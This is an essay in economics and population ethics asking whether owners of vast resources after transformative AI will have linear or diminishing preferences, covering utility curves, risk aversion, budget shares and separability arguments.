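# Linear and Sublinear Preferences over Resources after Transformative AI

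## The question and the terms it needs

Preferences over resources describe how much a person values having more matter, energy and space, or the wealth that can buy them. Economists usually assume that each further unit matters less to its owner than the one before. Some writers on the long-run future doubt that this will still hold after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider a transition in which cheap machines take over almost all human labour, growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude, and automated spacecraft open other star systems to settlement. They put the number of stars within reach at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, provided no one else lives there, and estimate that these could support roughly 10³⁵ human lives over the remaining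 lifespan of the universe. How the owners of those stars use them depends a good deal on whether they eventually place less value on each further unit of resources.

Suppose Ruth and Omar each own a distant galaxy that they will never visit. Ruth wants a good life for her family and friends, while Omar wants there to be as many flourishing lives as possible. On the figures above, a single star supports at least 10¹⁵ lives, so Ruth can provide lavishly for a few hundred people without using up one star. A second galaxy would be worth almost nothing to her, and she would give it up for a small favour to her daughter. Omar could fill a second galaxy with as many people as the first, so to him two galaxies are exactly twice as good as one, and he would want a galaxy's worth of lives in return for giving up either.

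Whether a person's preferences are linear or sublinear is a separate question from whether they are selfish or altruistic. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes owners who fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves and value every extra simulation as much as the last. These owners are self-centred, yet they want the second galaxy as much as Omar does. An altruist whose one moral aim is that no child on Earth goes hungry has no use for a second galaxy.

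### Three shapes of preference

A utility function u assigns a number, the utility u(x), to each quantity x of resources. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay on decision theory, u(x) represents how good an outcome the owner could achieve with x, so the function already assumes the owner spends the resources well.

Preferences are linear when twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much; the formula is u(x) = x. They are sublinear when each further unit is worth less than the one before, and the usual example is the natural logarithm, u(x) = ln x. Saturating preferences are sublinear preferences with a ceiling. The simplest formula for them is u(x) = min(x, T), the smaller of x and some threshold T, so every unit counts in full up to T and units beyond T add nothing. Real wants would presumably level off more gently, but this version is easier to work with.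 The table sets T at 10.

| Resources x | Linear: x | Logarithmic: ln x | Saturating: min(x, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.00 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 10 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 14.51 | 10 |

Each doubling adds the same 0.69 to the logarithmic column, whether the owner starts with one unit or a million. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the example that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

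The logarithm flattens quickly but has no upper limit, so enough resources will bring ln x above any number. The physical supply may run out first. An owner who counts in stars has a utility of 0 with one star and only 41 to 46 with every star in Bostrom and colleagues' estimate. That owner would still benefit from another doubling, unlike an owner who has reached T. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* draws the same distinction among moral views. It separates bounded views, which set a maximum on how much any future could be worth, from unbounded ones, which can still be sublinear. It rates unbounded sublinear views as less plausible than bounded sublinear ones, but that judgement is about theories of what makes a future good and gives no reason to expect that actual people's preferences are bounded.

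Marginal utility is the value to a person of one more unit. For the linear owner it is always 1. For the logarithmic owner it is 1/x, so another unit is worth a millionth as much at a million units as at one unit. For the saturating owner it is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. A rich person deciding where the next dollar goes compares marginal utilities, not total satisfaction so far. Much of the argument about spending after transformative AI depends on that comparison.

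### Curvature as an attitude to risk

The same curves determine how an owner chooses between gambles, as long as the owner ranks them by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, Omar might have to choose between one galaxy for certain and a coin toss that gives him two galaxies or none. The certain galaxy has a utility of 1, and the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0, which is also 1, so he is indifferent.

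An owner with the utility function √x, another standard sublinear curve without a ceiling, would turn down the same coin toss. The certain galaxy still scores 1, but the toss scores ½ × 1.41, or about 0.71. She would accept the toss only if the prize exceeded four galaxies. Ruth would refuse it whatever the prize, since she would be risking everything she cares about for something she cannot use.

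An owner with logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, rejects any gamble with even a slight chance of ending with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Forethought uses ln(x + 1) in one example, which is zero when x is zero. If x is measured in galaxies, a certain galaxy has a utility of 0.69, and a coin toss for two galaxies or nothing has an expected utility of 0.55. The owner would accept the toss if the prize were more than three galaxies. If x is measured in stars, with a hundred billion to a galaxy, the owner would require a prize of about 10²² stars, more than Bostrom and colleagues think anyone can reach. Knowing that someone has logarithmic preferences therefore tells us little about how they would gamble with a galaxy unless we also know the unit and what they would have left if they lost.

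Economists use relative risk aversion to measure how fast marginal utility falls as wealth grows. It equals −x·u″(x)/u′(x), where x is wealth, u′ is marginal utility and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. Relative risk aversion is 0 for linear utility, ½ for √x and 1 for ln x, and it is higher for functions that curve more sharply.

Bostrom and colleagues think that most people have fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth, and plausibly in power too. For example, most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so someone with linear preferences would be indifferent. This preference is surely common, but it shows less about curvature than it seems to, because the life at stake in the safe option is the chooser's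 own. Someone could care intensely about keeping power over their own life and still be close to indifferent between power over a thousand strangers and a 50% chance of power over two thousand. A person might also value resources linearly but dislike risk for its own sake, in which case expected utility is the wrong description of their preferences. A refusal to gamble is therefore some evidence of sublinear preferences, but fairly weak evidence when the stakes are far smaller than a galaxy.

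### The claim

In Forethought's February 2026 essay, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor claim that linear preferences will decide most long-run spending. The essay is mainly about how people might pool resources for causes that all of them value a little. Most of it assumes linear preferences, and they defend that assumption with three arguments in one paragraph and a note.

One argument is that people will be extremely wealthy after superintelligent AI, so they will quickly satisfy the wants that level off. Anyone with any linear preference will then spend most of their wealth on it.

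The authors cite two theoretical arguments for linear preferences. One rests on separability, the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on people or places that neither option affects. The other holds that if the universe already contains far more good than any one owner can add, each owner moves only a short way along whatever curve describes the total, and a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses the second argument further.

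The remaining topic is ownership. People with sublinear preferences are less willing to take risks for a high reward, such as giving up guaranteed resources near Earth for a chance at more resources far away, which others may already occupy. The authors expect them to trade away most of what they have to people with linear preferences, and so end up controlling little.

These arguments can partly substitute for one another. If nearly everyone has a weak linear preference, the budget argument might be enough without any trade. If only a few people do, they could still end up owning most resources, as the ownership argument suggests. But neither argument helps if no one has linear preferences, and the budget argument doesn't establish how many people have them.

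Forethought calls linear preferences "plausible" and "reasonably likely", but is "massively uncertain" about the structure of people's preferences in the long run. It also describes a serious alternative, in which a person gives fixed fractions of their resources to different kinds of goods, say 95% to private projects and 5% to shared causes, whatever the prices and however large the total. No single preference ever takes over such a budget. Forethought thinks this pattern matches how people typically behave today, since donors who learn that some charities achieve huge amounts of good per dollar very rarely shift money between private spending and giving as a result. This evidence suggests that the fixed-fraction model describes present behaviour better than the linear one, but nobody has observed whether it would still hold after a millionfold increase in wealth.

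### Values that a small share can satisfy

Part of the budget argument predates the 2026 essay. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "resource-satiable values", and observe that in a rich enough world a small fraction of output would almost fully satisfy many values with diminishing returns. Ruth's hopes for her family are resource-satiable. A value is resource-insatiable if no amount of resources would satisfy it, as is the case with Omar's project.

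They calculate that for 5% of world output to provide every human being with $40,000 a year, at the 2018 population, the world economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. That is very little compared with the growth they have in mind. The level of generosity then stops mattering much, provided it is above zero. An extremely rich state that spends 0.1% of its output on foreign aid could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, and in a really extreme case it might hardly matter whether the figure was 0.1% or 10%. Similarly, they argue that a planner who cares mostly about consumers' taste for meat and only a tiny bit about animals would, at some level of wealth, act against factory farming. They call the resulting policy aim "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. The aim is for satiable values with a little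 support and no direct opposition to get the small share of resources they need.

Bostrom and colleagues are interested in the small share of resources that could satisfy every satiable value, while the claim about linear preferences is about the rest. If that share is only a few per cent, whoever still wants more decides what happens to the remainder. Satiable and insatiable do not correspond exactly to sublinear and linear, though. A logarithmic owner is sublinear but never satisfied, and would go on competing with Omar for the remainder, though less keenly. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this with the qualification "over reasonable expenditure brackets".

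Which wants are satiable also depends on what there is to buy. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises a passage on why rivals might find it easier than expected to share the gains from AI. People have diminishing returns to resources, which makes compromise easier, but their returns may diminish less in future if resources can buy more time instead of entertainments that nobody has time for. A billionaire today has the same twenty-four hours as everyone else, which would by itself explain much of why extra money does less for them. If Ruth could buy her family another million years of good life, and then another, her preferences might look nearly linear over a wide range without any change in what she cares about. How the rich spend now is therefore a limited basis for predicting how owners of galaxies will spend.

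### Wanting, having reason to want, and owning

Discussions of this topic often fail to distinguish between what people will want, what they ought to want, and who will own the resources. The evidence for each is different. Surveys, experiments and the behaviour of the rich bear on what people want. Separability is a principle about what is better or worse, so it bears on what people ought to want, and a person can find it convincing and still go on spending on their grandchildren. A forecast based on the theoretical arguments therefore needs the extra premise that people after transformative AI will reflect on such arguments and act on them. Some may, particularly when they are deciding what to do with a galaxy from which they will get no personal benefit.

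Ownership can vary independently of both. Bostrom and colleagues describe ways wealth and power might concentrate or change hands during the transition, and these need not depend much on anyone's taste for risk. Income might shift from labour to capital, or the first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an owner might resemble Ruth as easily as Omar.

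Suppose that 95 of 100 owners have purely saturating preferences, and the other five have linear preferences and hold 90% of all resources. A survey of all 100 would find almost no interest in a second galaxy, even though the people who want one control most of the resources. If a government instead divided the resources equally and banned their sale, those five would control 5%.

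## Why a small linear preference can take over a very rich person's budget

If Ruth cares only about her family and friends, she has no use for a second galaxy. But suppose she also has a slight linear preference for a universe with more flourishing lives. If she is rich enough, she will spend almost all her money on that preference, even though her family matters far more to her.

Suppose she divides her wealth between her family and new lives. Each dollar she spends on her family makes the next one spent on them worth less to her, while the value of another dollar spent on new lives never changes. She therefore spends on her family until another dollar would be worth the same to her in either use, and spends the rest on new lives. The amount her family gets doesn't depend on how much more she has. If she owns a million times that amount, her family gets a millionth of her wealth, and they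 live exactly as well as they would if that amount were all she had.

The argument also works when neither good is linear. Let the marginal utility of x be x^(−α) and that of y be k·y^(−β), where α and β are the relative risk aversions for the two goods, α is the larger, and k is the weight on y. Setting the two equal gives

x = k^(−1/α) · y^(β/α).

Because the exponent β/α is less than 1, spending on the steeper good, x, grows less than proportionally with spending on the flatter one, y. If utility is logarithmic in x (α = 1) and a square root in y (β = ½), and k = 1, then x is the square root of y. Someone who spends $1 million on y spends $1,000 on x, and someone who spends $1 trillion on y spends $1 million on x. Ruth has β = 0, so her spending on x stays constant. If α and β are equal, the ratio of x to y never changes, so neither good takes over the budget.

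The preference with the slowest diminishing returns therefore takes over the budget, whether or not it is linear. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach this conclusion in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to aim at what is morally best. They argue that if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to the preferences with the slowest diminishing returns. These could even be convex preferences, on which each further unit is worth more than the last.

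### How rich is rich enough

In an example from Forethought's 2026 essay on moral public goods, the relevant part of a person's utility function is √x + 0.025y, where x is spending on food, shelter and personal luxuries, y is spending on simulations of oneself, and both goods cost $1 a unit. The marginal utility of x is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025, the marginal utility of y, when x is $400. The person therefore spends the first $400 on x and everything else on y. That $400 is 4% of a $10,000 budget and 0.04% of a $1 million budget.

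Someone with the same preferences but only $300 would spend all of it on x, just as a person with no linear preference would. So if someone spends nothing on linear goods today, that is weak evidence that they have no linear preference.

The $400 threshold depends heavily on the weight of 0.025. Forethought's full formula has a third term, for goods that everybody values, with a weight of only 5×10⁻¹². If that were the person's only linear preference, they would spend nothing on it until x reached $10²², which is 100 million times the $100 trillion the essay assumes for the whole world's wealth. If ln x replaces √x, they would start spending on it when x reached $200 billion.

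These thresholds depend on measuring x in dollars, so it is easier to start from a person's current spending. Suppose someone spends $50,000 a year on themselves and, at that level, values a dollar spent on the linear good one-millionth as much as another dollar spent on themselves. Their personal spending has to grow by a factor of 1,000,000^(1/α), where α is their relative risk aversion, before they spend anything on the linear good. If α is 2, they start once their personal spending reaches $50 million a year. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is $50 billion a year, and with square-root utility it is $50 quadrillion.

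Forethought's claim that "any linear preferences at all" would mostly determine spending is therefore true only above a level of wealth that depends on the preference. This limit may not matter much for the owner of a galaxy. If each of a hundred billion stars were worth $100 trillion, the galaxy would be worth $10²⁵, a thousand times the highest threshold above. The limit matters more for someone who is only a million times richer than people are today, and who may make decisions about space long before anyone reaches another star.

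A linear preference also won't take over a person's budget if they have a stronger linear preference. In the full formula, a dollar spent on self-simulations is always worth 0.025, and a dollar spent on the shared good is always worth 5×10⁻¹². So a person acting alone never buys the shared good, however rich they become. This changes only if many people agree to pay for it together.

### What the linear good might be

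People often cite the budget argument as a reason to expect the very rich to become altruists. Selfish wants level off quickly and altruistic ones slowly, so even someone with a weak wish to do good should eventually spend most of their money on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the mechanism but doubt the conclusion, because self-interested wants can be linear too. Someone might want more and more copies of themselves or shrines in their honor, value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want galaxies as collector's items. Ideological goals unrelated to other people's welfare could be just as hard to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that billionaires today give away only a modest share of their income, which they treat as weak evidence against a large shift to altruism.

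They also mention positional goods, which people value when they have more of them than somebody else, such as more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. These fit the argument less well, because someone who only wants to be ahead has no use for more installations once they are. But if the rival wants the same thing, each has a reason to keep outspending the other, and the contest can use up both fortunes even though neither thinks twice the resources would be twice as good.

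Longer life is the item on the list that economists have studied most. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones asked whether it makes sense for Americans to spend a growing share of their resources on health. The share rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In their basic model, a person divides income between health spending h and other consumption c. Health spending buys a life expectancy of f(h) years, and each year brings utility u(c), so lifetime utility is f(h)·u(c). A third car adds little utility to a year in which the person already has two, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility.

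The best division satisfies

h/c = (elasticity of f) / (elasticity of u).

The elasticity of f is the percentage gain in life expectancy from spending 1% more on health, and the elasticity of u is the percentage gain in yearly utility from consuming 1% more. Hall and Jones use u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is relative risk aversion and b is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. If γ is above 1, yearly utility stays below b, so its elasticity shrinks towards zero as people get richer. The share going to health then rises, unless the elasticity of f falls faster.

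Hall and Jones chose a γ of 2 based on studies of saving, asset prices and labour supply. In their simulations, the optimal health share in 2050 ranges from 23% to 45%, and in most it exceeds 30%. The share declines over time when utility is close to logarithmic, because health spending has diminishing returns of its own. They define health status as the inverse of the death rate from causes other than accidents and homicide. They estimate that 1% more health spending raises it by 0.25% to 0.40% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04% among the oldest.

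The evidence for their explanation is mixed. Some studies find that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death grows about twice as fast as income, as the model predicts with γ = 2. But within the United States, individuals' health spending rises much less than proportionally with their income, which Hall and Jones think may be because insurance limits people's choices. National health spending has also grown more slowly than their projections suggest. Coey (2026), in an essay that applies the model to an economy with advanced AI, puts the US health share at about 16% in 2007 and 18% now.

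Even if health took over the budget, preferences over resources might not be linear. Suppose life expectancy grows as h^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and γ is 2. For a rich person, health spending h is then roughly proportional to c², so the health share tends to 100%. But lifetime utility grows only as wealth to the power θ. A separate linear preference, for new lives or for shrines, would eventually take over the budget from health.

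Ruth's wish for ever more years with her family would be linear if each extra year cost the same as the last and she did not discount the future. In Hall and Jones' full model, each successive year is worth 0.983 times as much as the one before. At that rate, an endless life at constant comfort is worth only about as much as 59 undiscounted years, so the value of a longer life has a limit.

Coey calculates that people with the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds would live for over 1,000 years on average, and expects a large and growing share of income to go to longevity if AI makes such gains possible but expensive. If AI makes them cheap, people will get the extra centuries and still have most of their money to spend on other things.

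### Budgets that split in fixed fractions

The budget argument fails for anyone with a fixed-fraction budget, which economists describe with Cobb-Douglas utility, for example

U = 0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln g,

where x is private spending and g is spending on shared causes. The marginal utilities are 0.95/x and 0.05/g, which are equal only when x is 19 times g, however rich the person is. Halving the price of shared causes leaves that ratio unchanged. With √x + 0.025y, by contrast, halving the price of y would cut spending on x from $400 to $100.

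Forethought suggests one way a person might come to behave like this. The person could have two parts with equal influence, one that cares only about private goods and one that cares only about shared goods, which settle the budget by Nash bargaining. Nash bargaining selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, compared with what each would get without an agreement. Here, nothing is spent without an agreement. If both parts have the same power function, the product is x^a·g^a, where x is spending on private goods and g is spending on shared goods. This is highest when each gets half, whatever the person's wealth, even if both parts have linear preferences (a = 1).

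The result changes if the private part is logarithmic and the shared part is linear. Forethought notes that the shared good then gets a growing share as the budget grows. If x is spent on the private good and g on the shared one, the bargain maximises ln(x+1)·g. The best division satisfies g = (x+1)·ln(x+1), so the shared good gets roughly ln x times as much as the private one. The table gives the private share in this bargain, in a version where the private part has 95% of the bargaining power, and in the two simpler models.

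| Wealth | √x + 0.025y | Fixed fractions | Bargain, equal power | Bargain, 95% private power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4% | 95% | 12% | 68% |
| $1 million | 0.04% | 95% | 8% | 59% |
| $1 trillion | under 0.0001% | 95% | 4% | 42% |

Bargaining therefore still shifts money to the linear good, but very slowly. If the private part has most of the power, a trillionaire would still spend two-fifths of their wealth on private goods. The strength of the linear preference doesn't affect the best division, because multiplying its utility by 5×10⁻¹² multiplies the product by the same amount for every possible division. A faint linear preference does much better in such a bargain than when the person adds up utilities, provided that some part of the person represents it.

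Forethought points out another oddity in the bargaining model. The shared good, g, includes only what this person spends on it, not what everyone else spends. The shared part of the person's preferences is therefore about having contributed rather than about the cause succeeding. That may describe many donors fairly well, and would help explain why they take so little notice of price.

Budget shares today could look almost fixed even if one preference were slowly taking over. Suppose the relative risk aversions for two goods are 1 and 0.9, with equal weights. The first good takes 28% of the budget when a person spends $10,000 on the second, and 20% when they spend $1 million on it. Such a small change would be hard to detect among all the other differences between rich and poor people. But the share falls to about 6% when they spend $1 trillion on the second good, and it keeps falling beyond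 that. Even a slight error in the fixed-fraction model could therefore matter a great deal after a billionfold increase in wealth.

### New things to buy

Personal wants may also be harder to satisfy than the examples assume, because people keep inventing new things to want. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that each additional horse adds less utility, and that total utility approaches a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else, so the ceiling came from having only horses to buy.

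In Trammell's model, a person spreads spending x equally over N different products. The value of another dollar then depends on x/N, the amount spent on each product, so doubling both spending and the number of products leaves the marginal utility of spending unchanged. The person therefore switches to the linear good at N times the spending that one product would require. In the earlier example, a thousandfold increase in the number of products would raise the threshold from $400 to $400,000. Someone whose wealth had grown from $10,000 to $10 million over the same period would still spend 4% on personal goods.

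Trammell also concludes that models without new products overstate how far growth will lead people to substitute other goods for consumption. The abstract of the 2023 paper making this point appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023).

New products can stop that shift completely only if the range of products grows at least as fast as spending. Trammell suggests a way to estimate how fast the range grows. People appear very averse to risk when they choose between stocks and bonds, but much less averse to unequal consumption over time when they save for a richer future. Standard models use one number for both attitudes. New products could explain the difference, because people will have more kinds of things to buy in the future. In his model, the curvature that economists infer from saving equals the true curvature multiplied by 1 − g_N/g_C, where g_N is the growth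 rate of the product range and g_C that of consumption. If the curvature estimated from risk-taking were 4 and the estimate from saving were 2, the range would be growing half as fast as consumption.

On those figures, spending per product would continue to rise, so its marginal utility would continue to fall and the linear good would eventually take over the budget. The figures are only illustrative, and Trammell does not claim that new products are probably the main explanation of the puzzle. Habits and competition with other people could produce the same pattern. To stop the shift, a person whose wealth grows a billionfold would need a billion times as many products, all genuinely different from one another. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not count, because people could already buy two loaves. Superintelligent inventors might keep up for a while, but some of their inventions,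 such as a reliable way to copy a person, could themselves be linear goods and would speed up the shift.

### People with nothing linear to buy

Some people may have no linear preference. *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who thinks that things are about as good as they can get if their friends and family live good lives and the future isn't abjectly bad. It also says that most people today may have no consistent numerical ranking of outcomes, in which case a second galaxy may have no defined marginal utility for them.

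One reply is that once a person has satisfied every other want, even a slight remaining preference determines how they spend the rest. With the saturating formula min(x, T), any linear preference with a positive weight below 1 takes every dollar above T. But that remaining preference could be sublinear too. Ruth might want to end hunger on Earth, then restore its forests, then build a very good library, and run out of ideas while she still has most of a galaxy. She might leave the remaining stars alone or give them to anyone who asked.

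## Separability as a reason for linear preferences

People who have no linear preference today could acquire one by thinking about ethics. In Forethought's 2026 essay, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor cite a result from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. They write that, among views that meet some standard technical axioms, only those that are linear in population size at a given level of wellbeing are separable in space and time. A view is separable if unaffected people and places can't change how it ranks outcomes.

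### Ancient Egyptians and a lost colony

Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would have a good life, and the decision would affect nobody else. Average utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the highest average lifetime wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. On their view, the child improves the world only if the child's life is better than average, so the couple's decision depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace this objection to a 1981 article by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

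Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, give a version with Euclid instead of the Egyptians. A parent can spend some resources on a disabled child, or have a second child and spend them on that one. The parent's lifetime wellbeing is 6 either way. With one child, the child's wellbeing is 5. With two, the first child's is 0, meaning a life as good as one with no experiences, and the second child's is 6. Euclid is the only other person who ever lives. If his wellbeing was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two. If it was −10, the average is ⅓ with one child and ½ with two. An average utilitarian would therefore recommend one child if Euclid had a good life and two if he had a terrible one.

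Another of their examples is closer to the situation of people who own galaxies. A small group leaves Earth, settles a planet around a distant star and loses contact for good. When the colonists face an important decision, it seems odd that the right answer should depend on how many people live on Earth or how well their lives are going. The colonists would also find it very hard to learn either of these things.

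### Why separability leads to addition

Blackorby and colleagues rank complete histories of the universe, using only the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. They assume the ranking covers every pair of histories and is transitive, and they add four axioms. If two histories contain the same people, and some are better off in one and none are worse off, that one is better (strong Pareto). Small changes in wellbeing never cause jumps in the ranking of histories with the same population (continuity). It doesn't matter who has which level of wellbeing (anonymity). Finally, for any population there is a critical level of wellbeing, such that adding one more person at that level leaves the history as good as before.

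Separability enters through a further axiom, existence independence. The ranking of two histories must not depend on people who are equally well off in both, including whether those people exist at all. The only rankings that satisfy all these axioms order histories by

V = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)],

where uᵢ is person i's lifetime wellbeing, α is the critical level, and g is an increasing function, the same for everyone. If g is a straight line and α is 0, V is total wellbeing. If g flattens out, gains to badly off people count for more.

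The proof starts with the critical level α for one population, which is the welfare level at which adding someone leaves that population exactly as good as before. The original members are equally well off with or without the new person, so by separability the comparison can't depend on them. The same α must therefore be the critical level for every population.

The next case is histories with the same people. If raising Ann's wellbeing from 5 to 6 exactly makes up for lowering Bob's from 3 to 2, then by separability it does so however well off everyone else is. Ann's gain can therefore serve as a fixed unit for measuring other people's gains and losses. With at least three people, such measurements give each level of wellbeing a score g, and the history with the higher total score is better.

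We can compare populations of different sizes by adding people at α to the smaller one until the sizes match. This leaves the smaller population exactly as good as before, so we can again compare totals. Subtracting g(α) for each person gives the formula above. When n people all have wellbeing u, the formula becomes n·[g(u) − g(α)], which is linear in n.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995) use a principle that looks weaker, "independence of the utilities of the dead", to reach the same formula when birth dates and lengths of life can vary. They show that in their framework the principle also rules out giving less weight to wellbeing because it comes later. An owner who accepted their conclusion would give full weight to lives in a galaxy settled a billion years from now.

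### From lives to resources

A preference that is linear in the number of lives is also linear in resources only if each further unit of resources supports as many lives, equally good, as the last. Suppose an owner with x units creates n lives and gives each one y = x/n units, which produce wellbeing w(y). If g is a straight line, the total value is

n·(w(y) − α) = x·(w(y) − α)/y.

The fraction on the right depends only on y. The owner chooses the y that makes it largest, and that choice is the same whether x is a planet or a galaxy, so value is a constant times x. Value stays linear in x even if returns diminish steeply within each life, because the owner can always start another life.

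For example, let w(y) = √y − 1, so that a life with less than one unit is worse than nothing. An owner with α = 0 gives each person 4 units. With 1,600 units, that owner creates 400 people with a wellbeing of 1, for a total value of 400. An owner with α = 1 gives each person 16 units and creates 100 people with a wellbeing of 3, for a total value of 200. These owners would build different societies, but both value 3,200 units exactly twice as much as 1,600.

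Resources may not be this uniform. An owner might settle the best stars first, or reach distant ones only after much of their fuel has burned. If the number of good lives grew as resources to the power of 0.9, doubling the resources would make the outcome 1.87 times as good, and a billion times the resources would make it about 126 million times as good. Relative risk aversion would be only 0.1, so spending on lives would still come to dominate most budgets.

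The critical level α can make a bigger difference. If it is higher than any wellbeing people can reach, every new life makes the world worse, so the owner does best to leave the galaxy empty.

### Who can escape the argument

Ruth can reject the conclusion without giving up separability. She cares only about her family and friends, so Egyptians and aliens never affect how she ranks outcomes. Her preferences violate anonymity, because she cares whose wellbeing goes up. Separability therefore gives her no reason to want a second galaxy. It is a challenge only for people who already care impartially about everyone and would like their concern to level off as the numbers grow.

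Some impartial people also think that creating a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. They can't treat all such additions as exactly as good as adding nobody, because then adding someone at welfare level 5 would be exactly as good as adding the same person at level 6, which contradicts strong Pareto. They therefore have to say that some outcomes are not comparable, and so give up the complete ranking that the proof assumes. By common-sense standards, that seems a fairly modest concession, and someone who makes it may see no reason to fill a galaxy with people.

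On other impartial views, the value of population levels off. One family of views combines total and average utilitarianism by multiplying average wellbeing by a factor that depends on population size. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, the factor is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three and 3 for any larger number. If everyone has a wellbeing of 10, the score cannot exceed 30, so the preference over population saturates. The Egyptology problem also arises again. Adding a person at 4 to a single person at 10 raises the score from 10 to 14, but adding them to four people at 10 lowers it from 30 to 26.4.

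Blackorby and colleagues object that anyone who holds such a view must decide which populations count as small and which as large. They find it hard to see how to do this without looking up how many people the solar system or the universe can hold, which is a fact about what is possible and shouldn't determine what is valuable. An altruist who wants her concern for new lives to level off at some number of galaxies faces the same difficulty. She may correctly reply that many sensible preferences contain arbitrary numbers, but this reply is awkward if she thinks she is describing what is good and not just what she likes.

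The philosopher Grill has proposed averaging wellbeing within each generation and then adding up the averages. An owner with this view would value a longer future without limit, but would see no gain in having two equally good lives at the same time rather than one. The view makes ancient Egyptians irrelevant to choices about people today. Tarsney and colleagues reply that contemporaries can be just as irrelevant, for instance people in galaxies too far apart to exchange messages within a lifetime. They also give an example with three people whose wellbeing is 11, 21 and 31. The first is born in the later of two periods and the others in the earlier one, so the averages are 11 and 26, which sum to 37. If the second person is instead born in the later period and everyone's wellbeing falls by 1, the averages become 15 and 30, which sum to 45. The outcome therefore counts as better even though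 everyone is worse off.

Even so, Tarsney and colleagues think that someone can be troubled by the Egyptology case without having to accept full separability, a question Thomas also takes up in *Separability in Population Ethics* (2022). Someone might dislike inequality between people who trade with each other or share a political community, and so reasonably think that the value of a new life depends on how well off its neighbours are.

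This exception gives a reason to consider the members of one society together, but not to consider societies together when they will never have any contact. Suppose an owner of galaxies accepts separability only between isolated galaxies, and otherwise accepts axioms like those above. Each galaxy then has its own value, however complicated its internal affairs, and these values add up, so two identical galaxies would be worth twice as much as one.

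### Does another similar life add as much?

A different objection is that the value of a population depends on its variety. Suppose a computer is simulating a happy person, and someone offers to run the same simulation on a second computer. Some people would pay nothing for the second run, because everything in it is already happening. They would pay something if the second person had slightly different tastes, and more if that person led a quite different life. On this view, each new life matters for what it adds to the range of lives, and a trillionth life much like the others adds very little.

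Whether this makes preferences sublinear over galaxies depends on how finely the owner distinguishes lives. Suppose there are K kinds of life worth having, a second life of the same kind adds nothing, and the owner avoids repeats. The value of n lives is then min(n, K), which is the saturating formula again. On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars could support about 10²⁶ lives. If K is 10²⁰, the owner runs out of new kinds after using a millionth of the galaxy. If K is 10⁴⁰, it exceeds the 10³⁵ lives that all the reachable stars could support, so the owner's preferences are linear over everything anyone could own.

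Exact duplicates are easy to avoid, since the number of possible human genomes is astronomical and people with the same genome can lead different lives. The objection therefore matters only if near-duplicates count for less. Someone who values variety in that sense might also think that, for the first few billion lives, each additional life adds more value than the last, because conversation needs two people and a civilisation needs many more.

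People who value variety can still accept that a good life is no less good for the person living it because someone else has lived one like it. They would say that two identical lives are each good, but that having both is little or no better than having one. They do have to give up separability, because on their view a child's life today adds less to the world if an ancient Egyptian once lived exactly the same life. This dependence on ancient history is less absurd than it is for average utilitarians, because it follows directly from valuing variety. The variety view seems the most credible way for an altruist to have saturating preferences, though it sets a ceiling only once the altruist has decided what counts as the same kind of life.

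### The costs of adding up lives

Additive views also have unwelcome implications, which give people a reason to reject separability. The best known is the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

Additive views with a positive critical level α avoid this, because adding a life below α makes an outcome worse even if that life is good for the person living it. But these views lead to the sadistic conclusion. If α is 30, one person with a wellbeing of −30 scores −60, while four people with a wellbeing of 10 score −80 in total. A world with only one miserable person therefore ranks above a world with only four people, all of whose lives are worth living.

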